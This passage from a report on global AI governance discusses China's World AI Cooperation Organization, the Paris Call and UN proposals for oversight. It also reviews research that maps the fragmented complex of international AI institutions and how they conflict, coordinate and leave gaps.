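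WAICO, UNESCO and the UN bodies all received the top score of 2 on a separate scale for how strongly each arrangement stresses closing the gap between rich and poor countries, so an emphasis on development does not set WAICO apart from the other universal bodies. The UN bodies and UNESCO pair development with human rights, while WAICO puts sovereignty first. Guey and colleagues recognise this, but "development-first" is a kinder description of WAICO than a critic would choose.

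They considered the objection that they had left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with nearly universal membership and a long record of work on the digital divide. They answered that it is a technical agency, not a general body for AI governance. This is a fair answer, but WAICO's functions are also largely technical and developmental.

Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro. They have published their data so that others can check the scores. They rated WAICO as having the least formal structure of the fifteen cases, but that score is now out of date. The signed agreement provides for a charter, voting rules and a defined membership, as well as a secretariat and a budget that do not exist yet, so WAICO would now earn at least three points and perhaps all five.

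Guey and colleagues also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries absent from Western bodies, that it would set no political condition for entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership. All three predictions have held so far, and only three countries out of 37 also belong to the Global Partnership. But the predictions were fairly safe, because China had already announced the open-door policy and there were already reports of which regions it had invited. Their success is little indication of whether WAICO will matter.

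### Competitive regime creation

Guey and colleagues read WAICO as a case of competitive regime creation, the founding of a rival institution by dissatisfied states. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane introduced the term in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). Germany and its partners did something like this in 2009 when they founded the International Renewable Energy Agency. They thought the International Energy Agency, which only OECD members could join, paid too little attention to wind and solar power. All states could join the new agency, and the two agencies later worked together.

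Parts of this description fit China well. It was outside the Global Partnership, the Network and the G7's code of conduct, and had little prospect of changing any of them. WAICO also departs from their membership rules by not requiring shared democratic values.

The idea is less convincing about which rules WAICO contests. The Western bodies have hardly any rules that bind outsiders, and a country can sign the Shanghai agreement without breaking a promise made to the OECD. American export controls on chips hurt China, but they are national measures that WAICO cannot lift. Chinese officials also say the organisation supports the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres, speaking in Shanghai, called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

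Guey and colleagues think the evidence best fits a more modest role, in which developing countries use WAICO to agree on common positions before taking them to wider forums. The list of functions supports this interpretation. Competition would become more likely if members adopted technical standards that conflicted with those of the international standards bodies, or voted as a bloc in the UN Dialogue to replace language on rights with language on sovereignty.

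Standards could also spread without any vote. Suppose a government gets its models, data centres and staff training through WAICO's matching platform, all from China. Its regulators would learn to test AI with Chinese tools, and its later purchases would have to be compatible with its existing systems. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be genuinely plural or lead to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice. The choice of suppliers will affect the outcome more than the voting rules do.

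### Whether WAICO centralises anything

A new body centralises AI governance only if it takes over other bodies' work or brings scattered work together. WAICO has not taken over any existing work, and the OECD, the UN panel and the standards committees carry on as before. China has also founded a World Data Organization in Beijing, so even the Chinese-led part of the field is split between two organisations whose subjects are hard to separate.

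WAICO may reduce fragmentation somewhat among its own members. A Kenyan or Laotian official could find in one place the training schemes, technology offers and policy advice that used to come through separate arrangements with China and other suppliers. This would save time and travel for ministries with few staff, as advocates of a central body have promised, though WAICO covers only part of the world.

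WAICO's supporters can argue that all universal organisations begin with partial membership, as the trade system did. But the trade system's founders included the largest trading powers, and outsiders joined to get tariff cuts in those markets. WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers, and its members do not promise each other anything comparable, so the United States gives up no such benefit by declining to join.

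Rival bodies with universal names could make a later merger harder. Each would have staff, a host city and governments with a stake in its survival, and a state unhappy with one could threaten to move to the other. Cihon and colleagues saw this danger in founding a weak institution early. The UN Dialogue and WAICO are less exposed to it for now, because every WAICO signatory is also a UN member and neither body has rules for a dissatisfied state to escape.

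### The declarations of autumn 2026

Governments kept founding smaller arrangements in the months after Shanghai. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

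The Paris Call has developers as parties, unlike the Global Partnership, which France and Canada also started. This makes sense for incident alerts, since companies usually know about a failure before any government does. But an alert system that leaves out Google and Meta will still miss a large share of the incidents.

The American and Chinese governments, which joined neither the Paris Call nor each other's preferred institutions, resumed direct talks on AI in May 2026. An agreement between them would cover most of the world's frontier developers, unlike WAICO, the Network or the Paris Call. It would also exclude every other country, which would revive the complaint that the UN Dialogue was meant to address.

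On 23 November, Guterres made a more ambitious request, asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN's record suggests this will be hard. The first report from its scientific panel came 21 months after the Global Digital Compact promised the panel, which has no oversight powers. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

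## 2021 to 2026: What maps of the regime complex show

By the autumn of 2026 there were so many international bodies and declarations on AI that tracking them had become a research subject. Cihon and colleagues had called for such work in 2020, when they recommended watching the existing institutions before deciding on a central one. They wanted to know whether the institutions' principles and rules conflict, whether the institutions take steps to complement one another, and whether they fill gaps in governance without anyone directing them. Lasting conflicts and gaps would strengthen the case for a single body, while growing coordination would weaken it.

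Researchers suggested studying the regime complex through surveys, network analysis and automated text analysis. A survey could reveal whether officials and companies had met incompatible demands. Network analysis treats each institution as a point and each citation between institutions as a line, showing which bodies the others rely on. Text analysis uses software to compare documents, for example to find statements that contradict each other. Surveys come closest to showing what happens in practice, but their results depend on who replies. The other two methods can cover many more institutions, but only through what those institutions have put in writing. Most of the later studies work from documents.

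### Schmitt's map of 2021

In 2021, Lewin Schmitt drew one of the first maps of the regime complex. It sorts the main international actors by who led them and by whether they worked within existing arrangements or created something new.

| | Within existing arrangements | New instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Led by governments | G7, G20, UN talks on autonomous weapons, Council of Europe | Global Partnership on AI, AI Partnership for Defense |
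| Led by others | UN, European Commission, OECD, standards organisations | Partnership on AI, founded by American technology companies |

Eight of the eleven entries are in the first column, so Schmitt concluded that governments and international organisations preferred to adapt what they already had. The OECD stood out because it hosted the secretariat of the Global Partnership and because the G20, which includes China and Russia, had endorsed its AI principles in 2019. Schmitt saw an emerging regime that was fragmented, with several centres of decision, but gravitated around the OECD. The OECD cannot regulate, so its influence rested on its expertise and its ability to set the terms of discussion.

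Part of this picture has held up well. The Global Partnership merged with the OECD's own AI work in 2024, and the OECD now runs the reporting system for the G7's code of conduct. But the UN's scientific panel and China's World AI Cooperation Organization are new centres that do not depend on the OECD. Schmitt also doubted that the Council of Europe could agree on binding rules, because its members, which then included Russia, wanted different things. Russia's membership ended in 2022, and the Council adopted its treaty in 2024. Schmitt had also warned that geopolitics was intruding on technical standards. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) finds that the warning has come true, citing American and Chinese action plans and the reach of the EU's AI Act beyond Europe.

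Four instruments appear again and again in later inventories.

| Instrument | Year | Legal force | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019 | Not binding | OECD members and other governments that choose to adhere |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Not binding | All UNESCO members |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | 2023 | Voluntary, for companies | Developers of advanced AI |
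| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | Members, and other states that join |

*Governing AI With Intelligence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the OECD and UNESCO with setting baselines for national policy, but describes the landscape as "more tropical rainforest than formal garden". Even careful scoring of such instruments can hide important differences. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* gives the OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention the same score for formal structure, four out of five, although only the convention can create legal duties.

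### More than a hundred institutions

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) used a Council of Europe inventory that recorded 166 initiatives by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, against 154 by national authorities. International organisations had overtaken national authorities in 2020. Over a similar period, an OECD database listed more than 700 national initiatives from 60 countries and territories. The two sources clearly count different things, so neither total reliably measures how crowded the field is.

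The political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg built a dataset of institutions instead. *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith's conference paper behind the dataset, sets out four dimensions and tracks them from 2015 to 2024. Roughly, scale is the number of institutions, diversity is how much they differ in kind, density is how closely they overlap and connect, and hierarchy is whether any of them ranks above the rest.

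The dataset covers more than a hundred institutions. According to the WAICO study, Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The lack of hierarchy confirms that the term regime complex fits. The concentration in Europe is more troubling because most developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese, so many of the institutions are far from the companies whose behaviour they would need to change.

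The weak division of labour is the finding most relevant to the choice between one body and several. Klein and Patrick argued in 2024 that separate institutions could make progress on different subjects at the same time, but this works only if they do different things. Kerry and colleagues could answer that overlap provides redundancy. That is valuable where a second body could take over if the first failed, as one testing institute might for another. Ten sets of similar principles offer little such protection because none of them is enforceable.

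*The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026), a later handbook chapter, describes the field along similar dimensions and compares it with other transnational issues. Such comparisons are needed to judge whether a hundred institutions is many or few. Environmental policy has many more than a hundred agreements, although agreements and institutions are different units. AI is also a younger field, and a weak division of labour in 2024 could reflect early experimentation as easily as a permanent fault.

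### Conflict: the same words in different laws

Official EU, US and Chinese documents on AI share many terms, including "safety", "risk" and "accountability". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tested whether these terms mean the same thing in each. They collected policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and used software to record which terms appeared together within a moving window of fifteen words. They then identified the terms with the most connections, the terms linked to other well-connected terms, and the terms most closely associated with "safety".

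| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms at the core of enforcement | Conformity assessment, notified bodies | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
| Term most closely tied to safety | Health | Robustness | Stability |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that the three have no common standard for comparing results. They argue that no technical adjustment could make a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products for the European market, give a Chinese regulator the information it needs. They recommend ways of translating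 between the systems instead of universal standards.

Guo and Zhang measure how closely two terms are linked by comparing how often they appear in the same fifteen-word window with how often they would by chance. A score of 0 means they appear together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together. In the American texts, "robustness" and "safety" score 0.38. "Robustness" appears in 15 windows, and "safety" appears in 14 of them, where chance would predict about two. But the window moves along the text one word at a time, so a word used only once appears in fifteen windows. The American score therefore probably comes from a single mention of "robustness" right beside "safety". The European link between safety and health is much firmer, with 715 shared windows.

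The type of document also affects the result. The AI Act is a detailed product law that gives certifiers legal duties, so it mentions them often, while an executive order has less reason to. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and that enforcement may differ.

Even if the three systems have different purposes, they do not necessarily conflict. A company could, at some cost, certify a product in Europe, test its reliability for American customers and label its output in China without breaking any rules. *The complex effects of regime complexity* (2025) argues that the effects of overlapping institutions depend on why actors turn an overlap into an open dispute about which norms should prevail. The dispute over genetically modified food, for example, broke out because the United States wanted to sell crops that Europe was reluctant to buy. Comparing texts can show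 where such a dispute might arise, but not who would gain from starting one.

### Coordination: anchors and hooks

Other researchers have looked for links between instruments. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarises an April 2026 meeting where the Forum for Cooperation on AI discussed a draft report, *Decoding AI Governance*. The Brookings Institution published the summary in July.

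The draft contains three tools. A "stack" sorts instruments by how abstract they are, and it grew from eight layers to fifteen between 2020 and 2025. A "map" sorts them by subject, such as transparency or accountability. The third tool, "anchors and hooks", traces how the instruments relate. An anchor provides a foundation for other instruments, and a hook builds on an anchor in another layer or subject area.

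The reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code can be placed in all three. In the stack, it is more concrete than the code because it turns promises into questions for companies to answer. On the map, it belongs under risk management and transparency. It is an anchor when other instruments for identifying and managing risks build on it, and a hook when it connects to the transparency duties in the EU's AI Act. A developer that has already described its risk assessments for the G7 framework might reuse much of the material for European regulators, but they would still decide whether it met the law.

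The draft report concludes that well-connected instruments can keep the system coherent even if rules never converge. Participants in the meeting liked the tools but warned of "anchor inflation", in which so many instruments count as foundations that the label no longer helps anyone decide which to follow. They thought the OECD's principles and its definition of AI came closest to a universal anchor, which fits Schmitt's finding five years earlier. They also wanted practical guides showing companies how far compliance with one framework satisfies another. Some said that reconciling overlapping duties is hardest for small organisations and public bodies.

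The participants saw divergence mostly in language and infrastructure rather than in underlying goals, whereas Guo and Zhang think the goals differ. Both could be right about different countries. The summary mentions instruments from the OECD, the G7, the EU, Singapore and the United States, but none from China. Many differences within the group it mentions are probably technical. For example, American and British testers scored the same model differently because they had prompted it differently. The strongest evidence of coordination would be two regulators accepting the same assessment. Participants named mutual recognition as an aim, and shared terms, benchmarks and assessment procedures as the means to it.

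### Gaps: weapons, agents and absent countries

Military AI has the least coverage. Schmitt's 2021 map has only two entries devoted to it, the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the AI Partnership for Defense, a group of American allies that first met in September 2020. Since then, governments have mostly founded bodies that avoid the subject, including the UN panel and the World AI Cooperation Organization. This fits Max's argument that only commercial AI has a regime complex.

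Existing law can still apply to AI where a map of AI institutions shows a gap. Tallberg and colleagues point out that governments can develop international rules by reinterpreting an existing rule, adding to it, or writing a new one. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, and governments could apply that duty to autonomous weapons without founding a new body. In 2015 governments added to an existing rule by amending the 1968 road traffic convention to cover driverless cars. Answering Cihon and colleagues' question about gaps therefore requires a survey of existing law as well as a list of new bodies.

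For the most advanced civilian systems, several bodies study risks and test models, but none can compel a developer to cooperate internationally. Gaps can also open quickly, as they have with AI agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* finds that the G7's Hiroshima process, the Council of Europe convention, the Bletchley declaration and the UN advisory body all address AI risks without specifically covering how to identify an AI system and govern what it may do. Singapore, acting alone, made the first response when it published a national framework for agents in January 2026. Other governments may find it a useful experiment to copy, as supporters of polycentric governance would hope, but agents can act on computers in any country.

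Much of the world is also missing from these maps. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, uses a database of 734 initiatives in 78 countries and regional organisations to examine whether AI policy is gaining ground in the Global South. More than half of the UN's members do not appear in the database, although some may have policies that its compilers did not find. Even well-informed campaigners have trouble following the field. GPD's *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023, last updated in February 2026) assesses how far initiatives align with human rights, so that advocates can decide where to spend their limited time. The need for such a guide supports Cihon and colleagues' earlier concern that having many forums keeps critics from taking part.

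### Maas's account of a changing complex

After the 2020 comparison, Matthijs Maas took a wider approach to these institutions in his doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted to the University of Copenhagen in September 2020. He combined research on regulating technology, international law and regime complexes, and examined a regime complex's origins, structure, evolution and consequences, as well as the strategies open to those who want to shape it. Most maps deal with structure. Studying consequences requires evidence of what institutions achieve, and studying strategy requires knowing who has the power to change them.

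Maas's book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, organises the problem around three kinds of change. The uses and effects of AI systems change, as the spread of agents illustrates. AI can also change international law, for instance if governments use it to monitor compliance with treaties or to find arguments for evading them. The politics of the regime complex change as governments join, leave and found institutions. He argues that approaches that ignore these changes will be too static.

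The Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg dataset ends in 2024, before the UN panel, the Shanghai agreement and the Paris Call. Participants in the April meeting asked for maps that someone would keep up to date, since AI governance can change within a week. They also wanted the maps to record cases where an institution's actual work had drifted from its official role.

### Links are not effects

Even a current and complete map would not show whether the institutions change what developers do. *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Furendal and Lundgren, 2026) defines global governance broadly enough to include informal networks and practices, which are harder to count than organisations. Some important events would also not appear on such a map, such as British testers' loss of early access to new American models in September 2026, because no institution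 opened or closed and no document lost a citation.

A map's links can also make institutions look more influential than they are. Officials can cite the OECD principles out of habit, and a company can complete a G7 report by describing what it already does. To find an effect, researchers would need to know whether an institution caused a developer to run an extra test, delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. They could compare developers that joined a reporting scheme with similar ones that did not, before and after it began. But careful companies may be more willing to join, and the sample would be small because only a few companies build frontier models. Interviewing the staff who make release decisions could help, but companies have reasons to credit themselves for good conduct and blame regulators for delays.
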